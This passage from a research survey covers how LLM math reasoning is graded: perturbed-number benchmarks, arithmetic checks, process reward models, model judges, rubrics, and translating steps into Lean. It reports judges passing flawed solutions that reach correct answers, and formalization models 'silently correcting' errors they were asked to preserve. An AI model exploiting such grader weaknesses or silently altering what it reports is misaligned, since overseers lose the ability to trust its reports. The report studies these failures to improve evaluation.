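| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.6 | 75.7 | 61.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strictest score, but comparing it with accuracy on the original problems is misleading. A model with an independent 97% chance of solving each version would solve all five for only 86% of problems, even if changing the numbers made no difference. The average over versions is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the three stronger models lost 6 or 7 points. On the easier AMC problems, the same three models fell from 100% to between 98% and 99%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 36.9% to 22.7%. Memorization is a plausible explanation for the smaller model's drop, since that model could also complete many MATH-500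 problems from memory.

More recent results conflict. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the ReasonAgain problems. When the models wrote step-by-step explanations, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 97.3% to 72.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's fell from 97.0% to 73.8%. When they wrote programs instead, their accuracy still fell by 14 and 20 points. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that models reproduce solution patterns without grasping the underlying structure.

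There are reasons to doubt this. The new models score about as well on the variants as GPT-4o did in 2024, which would be surprising if the variants were sound. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 8% of the reference answers for the GSM8K variants and 17% of those for the MATH variants are wrong. They report, however, that removing noisy examples changed the drops only modestly. They also limited reasoning models to 2,048 tokens per answer, which may have cut off some solutions.

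*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) likewise reports substantial drops on automatically generated variants. Its new answers also come from programs that a language model inferred, and the numerical precision is unspecified, according to *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026).

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), which compares 16 model configurations on 346 problems before and after a change of numbers. Only one configuration, Kimi K2.6, had a statistically significant change in score, a gain of 2.3 points. With 16 comparisons, about one such result is likely by chance. Changing the numbers therefore had little or no detectable effect on these models' scores.

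Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested adding an irrelevant remark to a problem, which leaves the correct answer the same. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five. GPT-4o answered 63.1% of such problems correctly.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using newly generated remarks because the originals were never published. The drop was at first similar to the original one. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks to be irrelevant, and on those problems the models lost at most 2 points, which is within chance variation. Some of the original failures may therefore have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. But the filter may also have selected easy cases, since a remark that one language model recognizes as irrelevant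 probably won't mislead another.

### What a failure on new numbers means

New numbers can make a sensible problem absurd. If Mia has 16 pens and gives away 20, the formula gives −4, and a response that objects to the question is better than the reference answer. The environmental science benchmark leaves 90 of its 436 problems unchanged because new numbers couldn't be chosen safely.

A change can also alter the mathematics. One of Yao and colleagues' problems asks for x + y, where x and y are positive and

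y³ = x², (y − x)² = 4y²

The answer is 36. They replace the 4 only with larger square numbers, such as 9 or 16, which keeps the answer a whole number. With 1/4 instead, x can be either half of y or one and a half times y, so the problem has two answers. Zhou and colleagues excluded AIME problems for a related reason. The intended solution often depends on a special relationship between the given numbers, and new numbers may require a different method.

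For the same reason, a method can be sound for the original problem and fail on a variant. Mia's 8 pens are exactly two packs of 4, so a program can correctly count whole packs:

```python
packs_given = given_away // pens_per_pack
pens_left = (packs - packs_given) * pens_per_pack
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. With 4 pens per pack, the program gives the right answer, 8. With 5, it counts one whole pack given away instead of 1.6 and returns 15 instead of 12. The program therefore isn't a general solution, though solving the original problem didn't require one.

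When a model answers in words, the link to the original solution is even weaker, because the model writes a new solution for each version of the problem. It may reason well the first time and make an arithmetic slip the second, or guess the first answer and then solve the new version properly. The results are evidence of how reliably the model solves problems of that type, but they can't establish whether a particular explanation was sound.

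## Natural-language rationales: checking the arithmetic and judging the steps

To tell whether a particular explanation is sound, a grader has to examine its steps. A calculator can check some of the arithmetic, but a person or a model has to read and judge the rest.

### Calculations in the text

GSM8K makes the arithmetic easy to find. Each solution repeats its calculations inside double angle brackets, so a solution to the pens problem would look like this:

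```
Mia buys 4*4 = <<4*4=16>>16 pens.
She has 16-8 = <<16-8=8>>8 pens left.
#### 8
```

The last line gives the final answer. A program can find the brackets, evaluate the expression to the left of the equals sign and compare the result with the number on the right. When Kadlčík and colleagues converted the whole dataset to their calculator format, they checked that every result was close to the recorded one.

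In this format, a model also uses the calculator for its own arithmetic. It writes an expression between two tags, the calculator inserts the result, and the model continues writing.

Most explanations have no such marks. For AQuA-RAT, Kadlčík and colleagues used a rule that finds text of the form "expression = number", deletes the words on both sides and evaluates the left side. If the result equaled the number on the right, they marked the calculation. They marked an average of 1.6 calculations per explanation. The rule worked well for writers who used equals signs consistently, but it usually found nothing in other explanations, such as those that put the calculation into words ("ten pages per day means seventy pages per week"). For uses that need most of the calculations to be marked, they suggest keeping only the explanations with at least three marks.

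Two explanations printed in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* show what else such a rule can miss. One problem asks for the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. The explanation gives 52C2 = 1326 ways to draw two cards and 4C2 = 6 ways to draw two kings, and then 6/1326 = 1/221. A calculator can confirm the last calculation, but deleting the letter C turns 52C2 into 522, which doesn't equal 1326. The other problem asks for the ratio of two trains' speeds. Its explanation starts with (27x + 17y)/(x + y) = 23, then derives 4x = 6y and x/y = 3/2. Every line contains unknowns, so a calculator can't evaluate them, although algebra software could check that each equation follows from the one before.

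A mismatch can therefore mean either that the arithmetic is wrong or that the rule misread the text. A grader can't ignore mismatches without missing real mistakes, but treating every mismatch as an error would make it reject the sound explanation about the kings.

In the pens problem, the check catches the errors in "4 packs * 4 pens = 18 pens" and "18 pens - 8 pens = 8 pens", even though they cancel out and give the right answer. But it accepts "4 packs + 4 pens = 8 pens", because the rule deletes the words, which are the only sign that the sum makes no sense, and leaves 4 + 4 = 8.

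### Overlap with a reference text

Another automatic method compares the whole explanation with a human-written reference. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* used two such measures, BLEU and perplexity. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, scores a text by how many of its runs of one to four words also occur in the reference. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the reference, and lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting each word is, on average, as uncertain as picking from 50 equally likely words.

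The table shows the results on 250 test problems. Each problem has five options, so guessing gives about 20% accuracy.

| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic text generator | 8.57 | 524.7 | 20.8% |
| With copying from the question | 21.3 | 46.8 | 20.4% |
| With copying from its own output too | 20.6 | 45.9 | 20.2% |
| The paper's own model, which can calculate | 27.2 | 28.5 | 36.4% |

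Copying from the question multiplied BLEU by two and a half and cut perplexity by more than 90%, but accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. The basic generator had mostly written very short texts such as "Answer should be D". With copying, a model could reuse names and numbers from the question that also appear in the reference explanation, so its text looked more like a solution.

The pens problem shows why overlap is a poor test of soundness. The reference explanation, given in the first part of this report, has 22 words, counting numbers as words. Changing "16 pens" to "18 pens" makes it wrong, but 21 of the 22 words still match, as do 15 of the 19 four-word runs. A sound explanation could instead count in packs: "8 pens are 2 packs, so Mia keeps 2 of her 4 packs, which hold 8 pens." None of its four-word runs occurs in the reference, so BLEU would score it far lower than the wrong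 explanation.

Perplexity is even less suitable for grading because it is calculated on the reference text, so it can't be used to check whether a solution that the model writes is correct.

### The first wrong step

A grader that judges steps needs one rule for dividing a solution into steps and another for deciding which steps to mark. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out both for 3,400 solutions by twelve language models. Each paragraph is a step. Some models start a new paragraph after every line and others hardly ever do, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide all the solutions again uniformly. They removed any solution if this changed its final answer.

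Their annotators marked only the earliest step with an error, or recorded that there was none. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. One problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get 208 degrees. Its third step then gives the formula cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, so the annotators marked that step. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator would miss this error, because the subtractions are all correct.

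Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. Suppose a solution reads "4 packs of 4 pens make 18 pens. Mia gives away 8, so 10 are left." The second sentence follows from the first, but Mia actually has 8 pens left. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics, is stricter. It counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, so both sentences fail.

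A reader may not notice an error until after the step where it starts. A solution might begin by wrongly saying that Mia buys 4 pens, but not look wrong until it subtracts 8 and gets −4. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where an error starts from the step where it becomes visible.

Recent models' solutions are also harder to grade because they often start on one approach, abandon it when it fails and go back. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, argue that a grader that reads only up to the current step often mistakes such a detour for the first error. In their analysis, such a grader found the first error in 49.2% of cases, chose the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. When the grader could also read the later steps, the share of wrong choices fell to 15.7%.

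### Labels from people

Marking errors by hand is slow, even for experts. The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions.

Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to five in total, until three had given the same label. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never received three matching labels. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of the sound solutions to GSM8K problems, but on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Scores on ProcessBench are probably higher than they would be on unfiltered solutions, because the filter removes the solutions that experts disagreed about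 most.

Human labels can also be used to train a process reward model, which learns to score each step. The best-known set is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. People labeled steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems as 1, 0 or −1. When Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on these labels, they counted both 1 and 0 as correct. Many of the solutions stop at the first error, which is enough for training but leaves few complete solutions for testing, and Zheng and colleagues counted only 90.

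### Labels from continuations

Developers can avoid most of the labeling by estimating each step's quality from what follows it. The process reward model Math-Shepherd uses this method, which works as follows:

1. Take a solution up to the step in question.
2. Have a language model finish it several times.
3. Compare each final answer with the reference answer.
4. Label the step by the share of answers that match.

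No person reads the step. Its label depends only on answer matching, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as a final-answer grade. After "4 packs and 4 pens make 8 pens", a model may conclude that 8 pens are left, which is the correct answer. After "4 packs of 4 pens make 18 pens", a strong model may notice the mistake, correct it to 16 and finish properly. In both cases, the faulty step gets a good label.

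How often a faulty step is labeled correct depends on how often the model recovers from it. Suppose a developer labels a step correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the reference answer. If each continuation from a faulty step has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the step passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If each continuation from a sound step has only a 5% chance of reaching the answer, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the step is labeled incorrect.

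Zheng and colleagues object that such labels reflect the abilities of the model that wrote the continuations, so they may not apply to steps by other models. They also point out that models often reach correct answers through faulty steps, especially on hard problems. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, add that better models may make the labels worse, because such models are better at recovering from a bad start. They suspect this matters most when a step is wrong only because an earlier one is missing or out of order, since a strong model can easily fill the gap.

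On ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd scored an average of 31.5, compared with 56.5 for the model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. The two models also started from different language models, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. Another model trained on PRM800K, Llemma-PRM800K-7B, scored only 38.4, so the starting model evidently matters a great deal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares methods in a shared setup and also finds that step annotations are particularly important on ProcessBench, where a model trained on automatically generated labels scored very low.

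### Scores on ProcessBench

ProcessBench tests a grader on faulty and sound solutions separately. On a faulty solution, the grader has to name the exact step with the first error. On a sound one, it has to report that there is no error. If a and b are the two accuracies, the score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

This formula gives low scores to graders that accept nearly everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, accepted every error-free GSM8K solution but found only 15.5% of the errors. The average of those two rates is almost 58%, but its F1 is 26.8.

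Besides process reward models, Zheng and colleagues tested model judges, which are general language models prompted to find the first error in a solution. The judges were given the problem and the solution, but not the reference solution that the human annotators had. The table gives F1 scores for some models of each kind. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH have the hardest problems.

| Grader | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
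|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | Model judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Model judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Model judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

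The older process reward models did worst, and their scores fell steeply as the problems became harder. Zheng and colleagues think the best model judges did better because they can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Newer process reward models do this too. GPRM-14B, from November 2026, writes an analysis of whether each step agrees with earlier steps, is used in later ones, is valid in itself and is relevant to the question. It also takes its verdicts on the earlier steps as input.

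GPRM-14B scored 75.8, well below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but their results include an earlier model, GenPRM-7B, that scored 74.3. The main advantage of these models is their size, 4 to 14 billion parameters, which makes it practical to score large numbers of solutions.

A model with a middling F1 can still report errors in many solutions that have none. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o identified the wrong step in 45.8% of the faulty solutions and accepted 58.4% of the error-free ones, so it reported an error in about four in ten error-free solutions. O1-mini identified the wrong step in 80.2% of the faulty solutions and accepted 95.6% of the error-free ones.

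### Subtler errors and full proofs

ProcessBench has become less useful for telling strong judges apart. *OPV* (2025) reports that most models that write long chains of reasoning score above 90% when they only have to detect whether a solution contains an error. The solutions in ProcessBench come from older models that don't reason at length, and the mistakes in them tend to be elementary. Identifying the step where the error occurs is still harder, and most open models in the *OPV* tests struggled with it.

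Finding the first error in a solution can be difficult even when the problem is grade-school math. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* tested three ways of using DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, where all the problems are at that level. The judge found the first error in 77.8% to 80.7% of the faulty solutions, depending on the method.

A model's results in checking older solutions can also be a poor guide to its results on newer ones. Llama-3.3-70B has an average F1 of 58.0 on ProcessBench, close to GPT-4o's, but its F1 for finding the first error on *Hard2Verify* was 2.5. GPT-5 was the best proprietary model there. The wording of the task also mattered. In ProcessBench, the model gives only the number of the first faulty step, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when they had to judge every step and the grader then took the first one marked wrong.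 *Hard2Verify* suggests that this makes a model inspect each step more closely.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests judges on proofs, which have no final answer to check. Experts marked which proofs were valid and where the others went wrong. The benchmark gives each judge one score for its verdict alone and another for whether its verdict, reasons and error location all agree with the experts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

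| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |

Each of these judges gave the wrong reason for about a fifth of its correct rejections. These are the judge's version of false positives, since the verdict is right but the argument for it is wrong. Such errors matter little if the grader only needs to accept or reject a proof, but they matter more if someone uses the judge's comments to repair the proof or train a model.

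### When the final answer is correct

Errors in the steps are harder to find when the solution ends with the correct answer. A judge that can solve the problem may check the steps less carefully when its own answer matches the solution's. Many solutions in ProcessBench have wrong answers, so those solutions are a poor test of this.

Sun and colleagues built a dataset for the purpose. They took problems with sound solutions, mostly from GSM8K and MATH, and created 1,001 flawed versions that kept the correct answer. They used four kinds of change:

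- They deleted a piece of information from the question, so the solution uses a fact that nobody gave.
- They put the steps in random order.
- They removed an essential step.
- They had a language model replace the reasoning with circular statements.

Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaw. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. Each gave a 3 to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and recognized at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They did much worse on the flawed solutions with correct answers. OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25.2% of these and GPT-5 51.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 79%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%.

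The effect was smaller in people. In the same study, 195 adults in the United States marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, compared with 80.3% of those with wrong answers. But the adults graded only solutions to GSM8K problems, while more than half of the problems in the models' set came from MATH, on which the models did worse. The adults also marked down about 17% of the sound solutions, more than any of the models did. The figures therefore don't show that people are better graders than the newest models.

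Part of the models' failure also depends on whether a skipped step counts as an error. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, so he rode 25 miles between the stops. It leaves out the subtraction 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the omission but assumed that the student had done the subtraction mentally, as many teachers would. The instructions did list logical leaps as an error, but none of the six worked examples showed one, and people also did little better than chance on missing steps.

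GPT-6 Astra's grading is harder to excuse in another case, in which Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution states that the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20" and cites invented laws such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote. The solution does mention that 20 and its double add up to the 60 vehicles, which is a valid check of the answer but not a derivation.

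Sun and colleagues also had a language model classify the judges' written reasoning. According to these classifications, judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. Some then missed the flaw, while others noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. The classifications are only a rough guide, since they matched human labels in about three quarters of a sample of 100.

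To test whether the final answer influences the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them, although the reasoning was unchanged. The answer clearly affects the verdict, but a wrong final answer is itself an error, so a careful judge should reject these solutions too. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would have found the original flaw if the answer hadn't influenced their verdicts.

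Process reward models did no better, although they are trained to judge steps. Sun and colleagues tested four models built for grading, three of them process reward models. Their accuracy on flawed solutions with correct answers was between 41.6% and 67.8%. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, counts a solution as wrong if any step scores below 0.5. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. The model may give too little weight to earlier steps, so that each remaining step looks fine. Another possible reason is that developers often train such models on labels from continuations, which reward any step from which a model can reach the answer. Sun and colleagues did not test either explanation.

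Even an imperfect judge can improve on answer matching. In an earlier example, 145 solutions matched the reference answer, and 45 of them (31%) were faulty. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the sound solutions and misses 16.6% of the faulty ones, as Claude Fable 5 did. It would accept 90 sound solutions and about 7 faulty ones, lowering the faulty share to 8%. A judge with o1's miss rate would lower it only to 27%. Natural errors may be easier or harder to find than these artificial ones, so the true figures could differ considerably.

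### Reference answers and rubrics

A judge may also receive the reference answer, a full reference solution or a list of criteria. A reference solution helps when the judge couldn't solve the problem alone, as it did for the annotators of ProcessBench. But the judge may then penalize a sound solution that uses a different method.

A rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, can avoid this if it describes what any valid solution must establish. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen et al., 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a 10-point rubric for each problem. The example in the prompt is a proof that four given points form a square. A student gets one point for stating a strategy, six for establishing the necessary properties and three for drawing the conclusion. The student may use sides, angles or diagonals, but showing that all four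 sides are equal isn't enough for full points, because the shape could be a rhombus without right angles.

Gemini then scored solutions with these rubrics, and Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the scores. Writing a rubric takes one call to Gemini per problem. Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring every step directly with Gemini would take about 200 calls per problem, assuming ten solutions of 20 steps each. When people checked 1,320 of Gemini's rubric scores, they found 12 too high and 7 too low.

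Mang and colleagues compared how well three small graders find faulty reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. F1 here combines the share of faulty solutions that a grader flags with the share of flagged solutions that are faulty.

| Grader | F1 |
|---|---|
| Rubric model | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-4B, with a prompt listing common kinds of faults | 0.549 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 0.381 |

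The rubric model was clearly the best of the three, but the comparison doesn't show that rubrics were the reason. It was trained on scores from Gemini, a much stronger model, while the prompted Qwen3-4B had no such training. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics. The rubric model also made many mistakes. The comparison counted any score below 10 as judging the solution faulty, and 17.6% of the solutions that received a full 10 were faulty.

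For their other measurements, Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge without a rubric. It received the problem, the reference answer and the solution, along with descriptions of six ways in which faulty reasoning can reach a correct answer. People had labeled 859 of the same solutions:

| | Gemini: sound | Gemini: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| People: sound | 462 | 93 |
| People: faulty | 9 | 295 |

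Mang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.90 for Gemini, which measures how well it identifies sound solutions. Their counts give an F1 of 0.85 for finding faulty ones, the task in the previous table. Mang and colleagues also write that Gemini makes very few false accusations, but by their counts, people considered 93 of the 388 solutions it called faulty (24%) to be sound. Gemini would overstate how common faulty reasoning is, since it flagged 45% of the solutions and people flagged 35%.

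Gemini missed 9 of the 304 faulty solutions, or 3%, far fewer than any judge in Sun and colleagues' study. The two sets contain different kinds of flaws, which may explain much of the gap. The difference in prompts could also matter. Mang and colleagues' prompt asks the judge to explain why a faulty solution still reached the correct answer, so the judge has less reason to take the answer as a sign that the steps are right.

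When a grader flags a solution as faulty, the flag is more likely to be right if faulty solutions are common. On OlympiadBench, where about half of the solutions were faulty, 87% of Gemini's flags were right. On MATH, where only 14% were faulty, Gemini flagged every faulty solution, but 50 of its 94 flags were wrong. A person who rechecked only the flagged solutions would correct 93 of Gemini's 102 mistakes while reading 388 solutions instead of 859.

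## Translating natural-language steps into code or formal proof

When a model judges a step, someone has to read the step to know whether the judgment is right. A grader can check the step mechanically by first having a model translate it into code, which a computer runs, or into a formal statement with a proof, which a proof checker such as Lean verifies. Translation into a proof checker's language is called formalization.

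*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls a step check written as code "checked rather than predicted", unlike a process reward model's score. But a model still has to write the code or the formal statement, so some prediction remains.

### Code that recomputes or tests a step

The translator receives the problem, the earlier steps and the step to check, and writes a short program. In the pens problem, the explanation that Mia buys 16 pens and has 8 left could become

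```python
assert 4 * 4 == 16
assert 16 - 8 == 8
```

A model can translate "ten pages per day means seventy pages per week" into `assert 10 * 7 == 70`. Python stops with an error at any `assert` line that is false, so the grader can check each calculation by running the code. This works even for calculations written in words, which a rule that searches for equals signs would miss.

The translator can also hide a mistake by correcting it. "Four packs of 4 pens make 18 pens" should become `assert 4 * 4 == 18`, which is false. If the translator writes 16 instead, the check passes. A grader can guard against this by having the translator write only `4 * 4` and then comparing Python's result with the number in the text. This doesn't catch the error in "4 packs and 4 pens make 8 pens", because `4 + 4` is a faithful translation and does equal 8.

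Some steps are claims about infinitely many numbers, which a program can't test one by one. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a whole number is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is. A program can confirm this for the first million numbers, but a proof covers every whole number.

### Formal statements and proofs

Checking a step in Lean usually involves four stages:

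1. A translator writes a theorem. Its premises are the facts that the step relies on, and its conclusion is what the step claims.
2. Lean checks that the theorem is well formed, but not that it is true.
3. A prover, usually another model, tries to write a proof.
4. Lean checks the proof and accepts it only if the conclusion follows from the premises.

For the pens problem, the theorem and its proof could be

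```lean
theorem pens_left (bought kept : Int)
    (h1 : bought = 4 * 4)
    (h2 : kept = bought - 8) :
    kept = 8 := by omega
```

The lines `h1` and `h2` are the premises, `kept = 8` is the conclusion, and `omega` is a built-in procedure that finds proofs about whole numbers. If Lean accepts the proof, 4·4 − 8 must equal 8. But Lean does not check whether the premises match the story. The translator interpreted "4 packs of 4 pens" as multiplication in `h1`, and Lean assumes that premise is true. Lean would also accept a theorem with the premise `kept = 4 + 4` and the conclusion `kept = 8`.

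A grader can reduce this problem by formalizing the question separately and requiring every solution to use the same premises, but the verdict still depends on how the translator reads "4 packs and 4 pens make 8 pens". If the translator takes it to mean that Mia bought 8 pens, Lean can prove the claim false, because `h1` implies that she bought 16. If the translator takes it to mean that 8 pens are left, Lean can prove the claim true.

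Proofs rule out some shortcuts that answer matching allows. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) includes a set of olympiad problems that require Lean proofs for this reason. If a model guesses a convenient special case, its proof has a gap and Lean rejects it. The models write Lean from the start, so there is no natural-language explanation to translate.

A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. The step may be wrong, the translation may misstate it, or the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists. The text and the checker may also follow different conventions. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), Lean's results matched the answers to a set of logic puzzles in 99.0% of the cases where the answer was "true", but in only 36.6% of those where it was "false". The puzzles count any statement that doesn't follow from the given facts as false, whereas Lean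 requires a proof that it is false.

### From whole answers to single steps

Early translators were often wrong. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) used a language model to translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof checker. Researchers examined 150 translations by hand and found 38 (25%) perfect.

Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) used Isabelle to choose among a model's answers in *Don't Trust*. Google's Minerva wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, a model translated the problem and the proposed answer, phrased as "Show that it is 56", into Isabelle, then turned the solution into a proof outline. Isabelle's automatic provers filled in the small steps. They took the most common answer among the solutions that Isabelle verified.

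This method solved 71.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67.2% for a vote among all the solutions. The figure rose to 79.4% when GPT-3.5 rather than Minerva translated the problems. Zhou and colleagues left out geometry and probability, which Isabelle supported poorly.

The results are weak evidence about the reasoning in the explanations. When Isabelle had to prove the answer directly from the translated problem without an outline, accuracy fell by less than 3 points in each of three MATH subjects. A solution also passed if any of ten translation attempts led to a proof. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong but provable statement, at least one of the ten would do so about 40% of the time.

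Liu and colleagues checked individual steps instead. GPT-4o translated each step into Lean, and the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried up to 16 times to prove it. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (70.6%, although the paper reports 72.2%) became valid Lean statements. Some of the rest needed no check because they only repeated or summarized earlier text. The prover proved 25,017 statements, or 81.2% of the valid ones and 57% of all steps.

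A valid Lean statement can still misstate the original step. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.9% of the valid statements to be good matches for the original text and 18.6% to be poor ones. The paper doesn't report how many of the 5,733 poor matches were proved, so the share of steps with a proof of the right claim could be well below 57%.

In one of the examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step to check is "So, the original price of the shirt was $36." The translator supplied the Lean theorem's premise that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, and that premise contains most of the reasoning. If the translator had mistakenly written 0.6, the theorem would have been false and the correct step would have failed.

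The proofs separated good solutions from bad ones only weakly. Of the steps the prover proved, 56.7% came from solutions with correct final answers, compared with 40.4% of those it couldn't prove. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a solution with a wrong answer usually contains sound steps too. Liu and colleagues therefore didn't reject a solution for one failed proof. They trained a small network to score the whole sequence of proof outcomes and combined its score with a process reward model's. When used to choose among five Llama 3.1 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the combined score reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the best reward model alone. The formal check needed roughly four to eight times as many model calls.

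### Mistakes that disappear in translation

A translator used for grading has to preserve mistakes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,179 error-free solutions from ProcessBench, which GPT-5.2 divided into 15,082 steps. 2,298 of the steps (15%) only introduced notation or values, such as "Let x = 5", and contained no claim to check.

GPT-5.2 then wrote a false version of each of the remaining 12,784 steps. On average, three model judges considered 97.8% of these versions false, and a smaller check by people gave similar results. Eight translators put the true and false versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each statement. If the prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had probably removed the error, which Cornish and colleagues call "silent correction".

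The table shows some of the ways in which it happened.

| False step | Translation | Why Lean accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | The translator corrected the number |
| The line segment is 12 units long (the correct length is 13) | 12 = 12 | The statement no longer mentions the segment |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, with n a natural number | Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so both sides are 0 |
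| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | The same claim, with x a natural number | No natural number satisfies the premise, so any conclusion follows |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | If change = paid + cost, then change = paid + cost | The conclusion is also the premise |

Claude Opus 4.7 did the translation in the last case. The theorem has the same weakness as the faulty pens theorem, since the mistake is in a premise and Lean does not check whether premises are true.

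The four translators trained specifically for formalization often silently corrected mistakes. Of the four, Goedel was the best at translating correct steps, but it also made silent corrections most often on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training a model to produce provable statements teaches it to repair what it translates. The four general-purpose models made silent corrections less often, but they are much larger and were explicitly told to preserve mistakes.

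When a simple rule, rather than GPT-5.2, changed a number or a sign to introduce errors, the share of altered steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. Cruder mistakes may be easier to detect and correct. Part of the rise could also come from changes that left the step true, such as turning "17 is odd" into "13 is odd".

The test detects only some unfaithful translations. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every true step and 0 = 1 for every false one would get a perfect score, although its output would contain nothing from the text.

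### Using proof checkers to label training data

Developers can avoid translating existing text by having a model write each step in words and in Lean at the same time. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used this method to label training data for a grader. Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 5, attempted proofs of about 17,800 theorems without seeing Lean's response. Steps before the first one Lean rejected counted as correct, and the rejected step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Another model call checked whether the words and the Lean code agreed, and whether a failure came from the mathematics or only from how the model had written the code.

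The procedure labeled 13,940 proofs, about 78% of the theorems. After filtering, 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps remained. The trained grader takes only natural-language text as input, so it can also grade explanations that have no Lean version.

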